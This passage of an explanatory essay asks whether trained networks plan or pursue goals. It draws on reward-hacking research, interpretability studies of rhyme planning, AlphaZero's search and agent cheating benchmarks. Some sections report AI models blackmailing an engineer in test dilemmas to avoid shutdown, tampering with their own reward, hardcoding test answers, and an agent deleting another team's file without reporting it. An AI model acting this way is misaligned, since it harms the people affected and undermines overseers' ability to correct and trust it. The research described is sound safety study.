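Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In the Sokoban agent's training formula, for example, the reward affects only the strength and direction of each change to the parameters. It makes some computations more likely to happen again, whether or not they are about reward. Turner argues that many people misunderstand this and expect a very capable agent to pursue reward for its own sake, for instance by seizing control of the button that delivers it.

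Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward. Selecting agents that get a lot of reward therefore need not favour agents that want reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In CoinRun, the reward always accompanied the coin, the final wall and the right end of the level.

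Mathematical theorems show that certain learning algorithms will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems require the agent to explore so thoroughly that it finds every source of reward, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He limits his essay to methods like those used to train the CoinRun agent, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the blogger Gwern Branwen disagrees about the argument's scope and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

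Turner's argument does little to support the view that fitted networks can't have goals. He expects capable agents to pursue things such as getting rubbish into the bin, rather than the reward signal itself. On his website, TurnTrout, he lists Yudkowsky's passage about loss functions among quotations he disagrees with, although both men deny that training an agent on an objective makes that objective its goal.

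Turner has since revised part of the argument for language models. In a later post on TurnTrout, he distinguishes two behaviours that people often call "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake. Turner thinks that nearly everything seen so far is specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged a Claude model to tamper with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

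However, he no longer endorses his earlier argument that an agent can't learn to seek reward before it has a concept of reward. Pretraining exposes language models to text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He adds that the evidence is hard to interpret, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. When a model writes about getting a high reward, the phrase might refer to doing the task well.

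### Same answers, different lessons

Language models learn from far more varied data than the CoinRun agent, but they can still learn different lessons from the same examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created an ambiguity much like the one between the coin and the right-hand wall. They trained two copies of a small language model on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable products or because they value American ones.

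Before the cheese training, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The cheese conversations alone could not have determined either result.

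Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar effect in a more serious setting. They put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Further training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

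They then generated new responses to such dilemmas, in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%. A different dataset, made of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

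The advice data also led to better behaviour on a broader set of tests, while training on dilemmas like those in the original test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Like the CoinRun agent, it had learned something that matched the intended lesson mainly in situations similar to its training examples.

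Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original blackmail fits the sceptic's view fairly well. Claude's safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, and they think that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. On this account, a model can act to avoid being shut down because fictional AIs do, without having a lasting goal of survival.

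Earlier training doesn't always have such a strong influence, though. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model similar to its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in fictional dilemmas, and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. Both then learned to reason about mathematics and code. The first copy gave better answers than the second on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the two did about equally well in most chat tests. In tests where they acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly from those of a copy trained on neither set.

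OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments differ in several ways that might explain their conflicting results. OpenAI's documents described what fictional AIs did in particular situations, while many of Anthropic's set out general principles and the character Claude should have. OpenAI also left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In Li and colleagues' tests of whether models would do harm to avoid being replaced, the documents worked best when combined with examples of good behaviour. Using both cut one model's rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5%, and neither came close to that on its own.

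## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

Large language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text, so the language-model version of "just curve fitting" is "just a next-token predictor". People who use this phrase often mean that the model chooses each word without preparing for any later one. Rhyming verse is a good test of this claim because a poet who doesn't plan ahead may reach the end of a line and find that no word both rhymes and makes sense.

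### What predicting one token leaves open

"Next-token prediction" correctly describes a language model's output, because each forward pass gives probabilities only for the next token. But the right probability for that token can depend on later ones. Suppose the words "Someone who handles financial records is" continue with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30% and "a clerk" 10%. The right probability for "an" is then 60%, because the noun needs "an" 60% of the time. A network that predicts one token at a time could work out the likely noun first and pick the article to suit it. It could also have a fixed tendency to write "an" after phrases about financial records, and arrive at "accountant" only afterwards.

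Transformers can prepare for later tokens because attention lets each later forward pass use the internal states from earlier ones. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that language models cannot plan because they predict tokens and not states of the world. *From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that this confuses a model's interface with its internal representation, and cites networks that read board games as lists of moves and learn to represent the board. The reply is right that the form of the output doesn't limit what a model represents, but representing the current board is not the same as planning.

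The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just" on other grounds. They first argue that a thing's function can change when its makers adapt it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and adapted it for children. WD-40 remains a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers don't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose. Language models are like Play-Doh, on this view, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. Second, they argue that if one model is good at baseball questions and another at baking advice, saying that both predict tokens doesn't explain why the first is no help with whisking an egg. They compare describing models only as token predictors to attempts to explain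 evolution through genes alone, which missed how genes work together in whole genomes and organisms.

Murray Shanahan disagrees with people who suggest that language models must be doing more than predicting tokens. He answers that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", and finds it noteworthy that predicting tokens is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

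Shanahan favours a deflationary description of language models but sets no limit on their abilities, so his view doesn't support the inference from "predicts the next token" to "cannot plan". The argument from function doesn't refute that inference either. If developers tuned an enormous lookup table until it gave good advice, it would count as an advice-giver without planning anything, so whether a model prepares for later words depends on how it works internally.

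### One couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. They then traced which features contributed to an output, and tested this account by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

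The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team at Anthropic had guessed that it would write word by word without much forethought. The traces showed something else:

1. On "it", the last word of the first line, features for the rhyming sound became active.
2. At the line break, before the second line began, these activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
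3. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".
4. After "starving", the "rabbit" features helped to raise the probability of "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model dropped the comparison and wrote of "a powerful habit" instead. They also inserted a "green" feature from another poem. The model then tended to end its line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

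Researchers inserted "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a silver moon and its gentle light, and the model's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". Inserting "green" changed that line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and inserting "rabbit" changed it to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced "a timid hare", so it may represent the animal as much as the word.

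TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as evidence against the view that such models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. That is fair for this couplet, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features missed some plans. Their method gives them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it doesn't explain how the model's attention patterns are computed. The experiments on the original model are stronger evidence than the traces, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat them because the model's parameters are private.

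### Telling planning from improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into criteria that a program can largely check. A feature belongs to a plan for a later token if it passes two tests:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those whose probability the feature raises most.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early changes the very next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text.

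If a feature for the later token matters only just before that token appears, the model is improvising.

Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line is respectable, but no feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" made a difference only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Two models can therefore produce similar verse by different methods.

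The same small model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues tested it on 60 short Python problems that it could solve. They classified it as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and the other 36 fitted neither label. In some of those 36, the later token was already in the prompt, and in others, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense.

In one of the clearer cases, the model was writing Python code to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from 0. When the model had written "sorted", a feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket where it would have put a comma, so the program no longer sorted by the second item. Without the suppression, the model seems to have written the comma because it was going to specify the "1".

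Another case is less convincing. The model had to find the nth tetrahedral number, using a formula that contains a "2", and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for that "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers, and a state in this kind of model depends only on the text up to that point, so the feature on "find" can't represent a plan to use this formula. They acknowledge a related problem, that some features pass both tests even though most of the tokens those features promote have nothing to do with the task.

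They also tested the base version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It still planned, but sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, it prepared for both "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign was enough to produce the right formula. The argument from function would class the base version as a mere next-token predictor even though it plans, so that argument and the evidence for planning are about different things.

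### When a later word is present but unused

A sceptic can accept that "rabbit" is active early and still deny that the model chooses anything because of it. Carrots and a rhyme with "grab it" make the word likely, and a likely word might stay active until the model outputs it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) illustrate the difference between predictability and planning with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no plan.

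They therefore require both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. When a model completes "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active on "Texas" and cause the model to write the last word. It would count as a plan only if it also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" can be predicted without knowing the capital.

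Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3, an open model from Alibaba, on prompts like the one about financial records. The smallest two, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Its "accountant" features were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. In the models with four and eight billion parameters, multiplying the strength of these features by five corrected many of the mistakes. Changing the features had little effect for nouns that take "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

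Activating the "accountant" features might make "an" more likely only because the two words are associated. To check, the researchers stopped these features from influencing any other features, which removed most of the effect. The "accountant" features therefore act mainly through other features that select the article, as expected if the model were fitting the article to the noun.

### The disagreement about couplets

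Writing a whole line towards a rhyme is harder, and the studies disagree about it. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's internal state at a single token near the end of a new first line. Without this change, one model followed a line about a house of "reddish brick" with a line ending in "every trick". With it, the second line ended in "sun and rain".

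Maar and colleagues tested whether a model had built the second line towards its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill the gap. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", would favour a rhyme for "brick" only if the line itself led towards one. All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. The test worked about as well on lines that the researchers had redirected, so the subject of the first line can't explain the result. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better. The researchers conclude that implicit planning occurs in every model they tested.

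Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with Qwen-3. The largest version rhymed about 60% of the time, and redirecting the rhyme worked in about 40% of cases. But the redirected lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning.

Part of the disagreement may be about how far ahead the models plan. In one Gemma model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, two attention heads carry the rhyme from the first line into the second, and they usually influence the wording only towards the end. Such a line can pass the deletion test even if the rhyme had no influence on its first half. Hanna and Ameisen also found that, in some couplets, features prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead. Many open models may plan only the last few words of a line and write the rest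 without a plan.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the information a probe can read. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state at the line break. They then used activation patching to replace that state with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of runs. In every other model, it had almost no effect, although patching the rhyme word itself usually worked.

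For most of these models, then, the sceptic is right about the line break. It holds information about the rhyme, but the model doesn't use it and relies instead on the last word of the first line. This also weakens some of Maar and colleagues' evidence. Changing the state on "brick" may only change the sound that the model looks up when it needs a rhyme, not an ending chosen in advance, but their deletion test doesn't have this problem.

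Gemma-3-27B resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku more closely. Ma and Rui traced its use of the line break to five attention heads, which by themselves switched the rhyme in 57% of runs. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But Maar and colleagues used a different method and more data, and also found that changes at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks the mechanism.

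### How far ahead models prepare

Planning is easy to find in rhymes because the rhyming word comes at a known place. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of long-range planning in two models that write out their reasoning at length. The study trained probes on the models across 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The model could in principle have the answer early, but the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped above 90%. Even in a model trained specifically on these tasks, the probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. On general-knowledge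 questions, the probe could partly read the answer from the start. This early signal was probably a first impression rather than the result of a plan, because it was less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply at once.

In stories, models appear to look further ahead, measured in events, but most of this apparent foresight may be information that any careful reader could extract from the text so far. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the physical world. Probes predicted the type of event at least four events ahead better than base rates did. However, predictors that saw only the text so far did about as well, except for the very next event.

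Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. Next-token training also gives the model the correct "an" even when it failed to prepare for it, much as it gave models the first steps of a path in the star-graph experiments. Models that train on their own outputs have to continue from their mistakes, so they may face more pressure to plan.

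### Imitating writers who plan

Human poets often choose a rhyme first, and that choice shapes the words leading up to it. A model that imitated their lines closely enough would write "like a starving" before "rabbit" because poets do, and it might not represent "rabbit" until it reached that word. Even excellent verse can't rule this out, just as the answers for the four towns couldn't show whether they came from the table or the route-finder.

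The insertion experiments can rule out imitation without planning in particular models. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted "green", the visible text the model was continuing was the same as before, and only the internal state at the line break differed. If the model chose each word based only on the sort of text that usually follows, the line should have stayed the same at least until its last word. Instead, the model replaced the moonlit line, from its first word, with one that led to a green meadow. In models that use their representations this way, imitation may explain why training produced planning, but it can't replace planning as an explanation of how the model writes the line.

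The step from "rabbit" to "like" could still be a learned association between a planned animal word and a comparison, which would make the model closer to the four-town table than to the route-finder. Nobody has shown the model checking that a draft line will reach its ending. Such a table would have to be large and flexible, because the inserted words come from ordinary vocabulary and the resulting lines are varied, but the experiments don't exclude it.

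### A word to aim for and a goal that lasts

Three of the four questions have fairly clear answers for Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet. The model represents a later word, that representation helps cause the words before it, and inserting a representation of a different word changes the line to fit that word. This is goal-directed computation in the broad sense, over a distance of about seven words. The sorting program is a smaller example. Gemma-2-2B's couplet is not an example, because its features for the ending had no effect on the earlier words.

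It is less clear whether any model chooses its ending by a score. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active and the model used one of them, but the researchers didn't find it comparing the lines that each would lead to. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) reports that models retain information about correct continuations they don't go on to use, but a model can represent two options without comparing them. Such evidence is also hard to interpret. In an experiment in *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a probe could have identified the path a model didn't take by working out which one it took and eliminating it. With that shortcut removed, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Sion adds that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

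These aims are also very short-lived. In the carrot couplet, the features for the ending were active only at the line break, and the researchers could replace "rabbit" with "green" without affecting the model's next conversation. A lasting goal would have to influence different choices in different situations, including ones where no particular word reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen relate this to scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. They saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, and note that tracing a hidden goal would mean starting from a question as general as why the model made a suggestion, rather than from a single word such as "accountant".

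## Fitted networks inside a loop, from AlphaZero to language-model agents

Most of the researchers discussed so far looked for planning inside a trained network, whereas Davis would look at the larger system that contains it. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, he guesses that people will deliberately build goal-directed systems with fitted functions as critical components. His example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. On this view, knowing that every network in a system is a fitted curve doesn't settle whether the system pursues a goal.

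Davis doesn't find this especially reassuring. He imagines a program of the same design that acts in the real world, with a fitted function that estimates how much money each action will bring into a bank account. If the program's search finds that fraud brings in money, further training will steer it towards more fraud. This doesn't require a hidden agent inside the network, because the fraud results from a function that does what its makers fitted it to do, even though they chose the wrong function to fit.

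### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero one network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest of the program is ordinary code that carries out a Monte Carlo tree search. It explores possible continuations in a series of simulations, each with four steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls selection, expansion, evaluation and backup:

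1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. It adds that position to its tree.
3. The network estimates v for the new position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the result instead.
4. The program passes this value back along the path and updates the average for every move on it.

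*AlphaDDA* (2021), which adapts a trained AlphaZero system to the level of a human training partner, gives the score for a move a in position s as:

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the simulations that included the move, and P is the probability the network assigned to it. N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts visits to the move, and c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good results in the simulations. The second favours moves with a high P, but it shrinks as a move is visited more often.

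In the knight sacrifice from the Leela experiments, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that White's only alternative is a quiet move, and that the network assigns 60% probability to the quiet move and 40% to the sacrifice. Here c is 1, the network's first evaluation of the starting position counts as a visit, and all values are from White's side. The values in the last column are invented, except for the checkmates.

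| Simulation | Score of quiet move | Score of knight move | Line the search follows | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Quiet move | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.57 | Knight to g6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.35 | Quiet move, Black's reply | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Knight to g6, pawn captures | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Knight to g6, pawn captures, rook to h4 | +1 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.51 | The same line again | +1 |

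In the fifth simulation, for example, the knight move has two visits with an average value of −0.1. Its score is −0.1 + 0.4 × √5 / 3, or 0.20, just enough to beat the quiet move. The search then follows the knight move to checkmate, which sharply raises the move's average value.

After six simulations, the knight move has four visits and the quiet move has two. In a competitive game, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it sacrifices the knight, although its network gave the quiet move a higher probability.

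### Fitting the network to the search

The search has now produced a better answer than the network did, and training uses that answer as an example to fit. The loss is:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the game's final result, p is the network's probabilities, and π is each move's share of the visits. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large parameters. In the example, the targets are 33% for the quiet move and 67% for the knight. Matching them would lower the second part of the loss from 0.78 to 0.64. If White goes on to win, training also pushes v for the starting position towards 1. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better targets, and so on. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and played 44 million games of chess against itself.

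The cycle can also reinforce the network's errors. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves on the network only while the value estimates are accurate enough. If the network had wrongly rated the position after Black's reply, and those beyond it, at +0.6, five of the six simulations would have gone to the quiet move. The search would never have seen the checkmate, and training would have strengthened the mistake.

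The cycle produced very strong players. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in much the same way, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion, according to Google DeepMind (2017).

### Where AlphaZero's goal is

AlphaZero as a whole is an optimiser in the strict sense. It generates candidate moves, compares them by a score and plays the best one. Nobody needs a probe to find this out, because programmers wrote the search. It is less obvious which part of the program contains the goal of winning.

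The goal of winning is in the rules of chess, which score a checkmate as +1 for the winner, and not in the search code. Silver and colleagues used the same search for chess, shogi and Go, and it favours moves that lead to high numbers, wherever the numbers come from. Early in a game, the search rarely gets as far as checkmate, so nearly all of its numbers come from the network's estimates. Training fits those estimates to the results of finished games, which puts an approximate copy of the goal into the network.

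If someone reversed the rule in a finished AlphaZero so that losing counted as +1, and changed nothing else, the program would avoid giving checkmate near the end of a game. Until then, it would keep heading for positions that its network associates with winning. Reversing the sign of the network's value estimate, v, would help only partly, because v estimates the result when both sides try to win, and the network would still suggest moves that are good for winning. To get a program that loses skilfully, one would have to train the network again. AlphaZero's search is easy to retarget, but its fitted network is about as hard to retarget as the Sokoban agent.

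In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that human programmers designed and hardcoded most of the intelligence on display in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and that learning happens only in specialised submodules. That seems to give the search code too much credit, at least for AlphaZero. According to Silver and colleagues, earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than conventional ones. AlphaZero also examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to choose which ones. The search in turn reduces the effect of the network's errors, which tend to cancel out because the search averages many estimates instead of relying on the most extreme one.

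Later systems used fitted functions for more of the computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how MuZero's search uses a network, instead of the rules of the game, to predict an internal representation of the state each move leads to. The search runs through these predicted states, but the procedure for choosing which line to explore is still ordinary code.

A commenter on Davis's essay suggested that people may talk past each other because they mean different levels of a system: the code for a forward pass, that code with training, the trained model with tools such as internet search, or the complete system in use. It is fair to describe AlphaZero's network as a fitted function and the complete program as trying to win, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

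### An agent that searches in text

A language-model agent also places a fitted network inside a loop, but the loop is much simpler. A program gives the model a task in words. The model writes some reasoning and an action to take, such as running a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The program repeats these steps until the model writes that it has finished.

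Suppose a shop's report shows too little income for February 2024, and someone asks an agent to find out why. The agent writes that the report may subtract refunds twice or leave out the 29th. It adds up the refunds, finds that they match the report and drops the first idea. It then looks up the sales for the 29th, which equal the missing amount, so it corrects the dates and runs the report again.

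That is a search, because the agent generates candidate explanations and chooses between them by how well they fit the evidence. The work is divided up very differently from AlphaZero's, though:

| Job | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest candidates | Network | Network, in text |
| Find out where a candidate leads | Rules of the game | Network's own reasoning, or a real test |
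| Judge the result | Network and rules | Mostly the network, sometimes an automatic check |
| Decide what to explore next | Search code | Network |
| Decide when to stop | Search code | Usually the network |

AlphaZero without its network would still have a search algorithm, though it would play chess poorly, whereas a language-model agent without its model would only be a program for passing text back and forth. Gallagher's joke about wheels made of little cars therefore suits AlphaZero better than it suits the agent, because the agent's model makes most of its decisions.

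Training makes the boundary even less clear. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of a search that fixed code carries out. Developers train language models to reason and act partly by letting them attempt whole tasks and rewarding success, which makes the text that led to success more likely in future. If attempts succeed more often when the model double-checks its work, training strengthens double-checking, even if no programmer wrote a rule for it. The commenter who listed the levels of a system also thought that describing networks as function approximators mostly stops being useful once they help choose their own training data or learn from an AI's feedback. The arithmetic is still curve fitting, as it was for the Sokoban agent, but it now fits the system's search procedure.

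Davis was right that people would assemble such agents deliberately, but less right about what the parts would contain. The designers supply the loop and the tools, while much of the search comes from fitting. A good deal of that search appears in text that anyone can read.

Imitating a search procedure step by step, with real test results at each step, is a way of carrying it out. The small transformer that wrote out depth-first searches did this even though each of its forward passes followed a heuristic. A sceptic might still object that the model only imitates the way people write when they solve problems. The objection is partly right, because what a model writes can be a poor guide to what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that written reasoning often doesn't map cleanly onto the final action.

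The agent is easier to retarget than any of the game-playing systems. If someone asks it to find the shop's best-selling product instead, the same parameters and loop work for the new goal, which is stated as a sentence in the input. The whole loop comes close to meeting the strict definition of an optimiser, which requires an explicitly represented objective. But the network still has to interpret the sentence, and nobody can point to a formula that scores every candidate.

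### Chollet's prediction about new problems

If fitted networks could only retrieve what they had stored, putting one in a loop would not help much with an unfamiliar problem. Chollet makes roughly this prediction in *Deep Learning with Python*. He writes that a language model's success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex, and that the model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data.

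Chollet designed a benchmark, ARC, to test this. Each task shows three or four pairs of grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own logic, so in principle nobody can prepare by memorising strategies. From 2019 to 2025, developers scaled up basic language models by a factor of about 50,000, but the models' scores on the original benchmark rose only from 0% to around 10%. Chollet thinks a typical reader would score above 95%.

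OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did far better at the end of 2024. It scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88%, above the nominal human baseline, at more than $20,000 per task. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version of the benchmark, on which o3 scored in the low double digits at reasonable cost. People took five minutes on average to solve one of the new tasks.

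Chollet objects that o3's high score took a huge amount of computation. He defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, and points out that one could in principle solve ARC by trying every possible program. This is a reasonable objection to calling o3 intelligent, but it doesn't support the argument that fitted networks can't search, because solving unfamiliar puzzles by trial and error is a form of search even when it is inefficient.

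These scores are from much older models than today's, and recent mathematics is a harder test. One new result concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points in a network. In the four-town example, it keeps the roads of 1, 2 and 1 kilometres and drops the 5-kilometre road. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds such a tree without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson reported in his November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

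The model can't have looked up an algorithm that nobody had found. It may well have combined techniques from its training data in a new way, as human mathematicians do, but that wouldn't support Chollet's view, because recombination on the fly is what he says deep learning models lack. The VP ≠ VNP proofs from the same month are further evidence against his prediction.

Chollet's prediction holds up better for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Such models scored around 10% on ARC, and under that restriction even GPT-5.4 could look only seven steps ahead in the star graphs. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field for AI, because training can reward correct answers and proofs that pass a check. Chollet expects future systems to learn the search procedures that programmers had to write for AlphaGo, with deep learning guiding the search towards promising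 programs. Language-model agents already do something like this, although much of their search takes place in prose instead of a formal language.

### Cheating as evidence of a goal

Solving a problem set by someone else shows that an agent can work towards an outcome. Cheating seems to show more, because the agent passes the check for a task while defeating the task's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

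In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The agent may have compared the options and chosen the one that would free the most space. Or it may have followed a heuristic, such as "delete the largest file", without considering what would happen next. Both explanations fit the behaviour, as "go right" and "reach the end of the level" did in CoinRun.

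A high rate of cheating also doesn't mean that a model is more goal-directed than one with a low rate. GPT-6.2 Astra might pursue the intended outcome just as persistently as Gemini 3.8 Flash pursues a passing result. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is better evidence about what training encouraged than about whether either model plans. Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and language models can be unreliable at spotting it, and instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that a program can identify it.

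Experiments that change one condition at a time are more informative. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, so they can't have been copying a teammate. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

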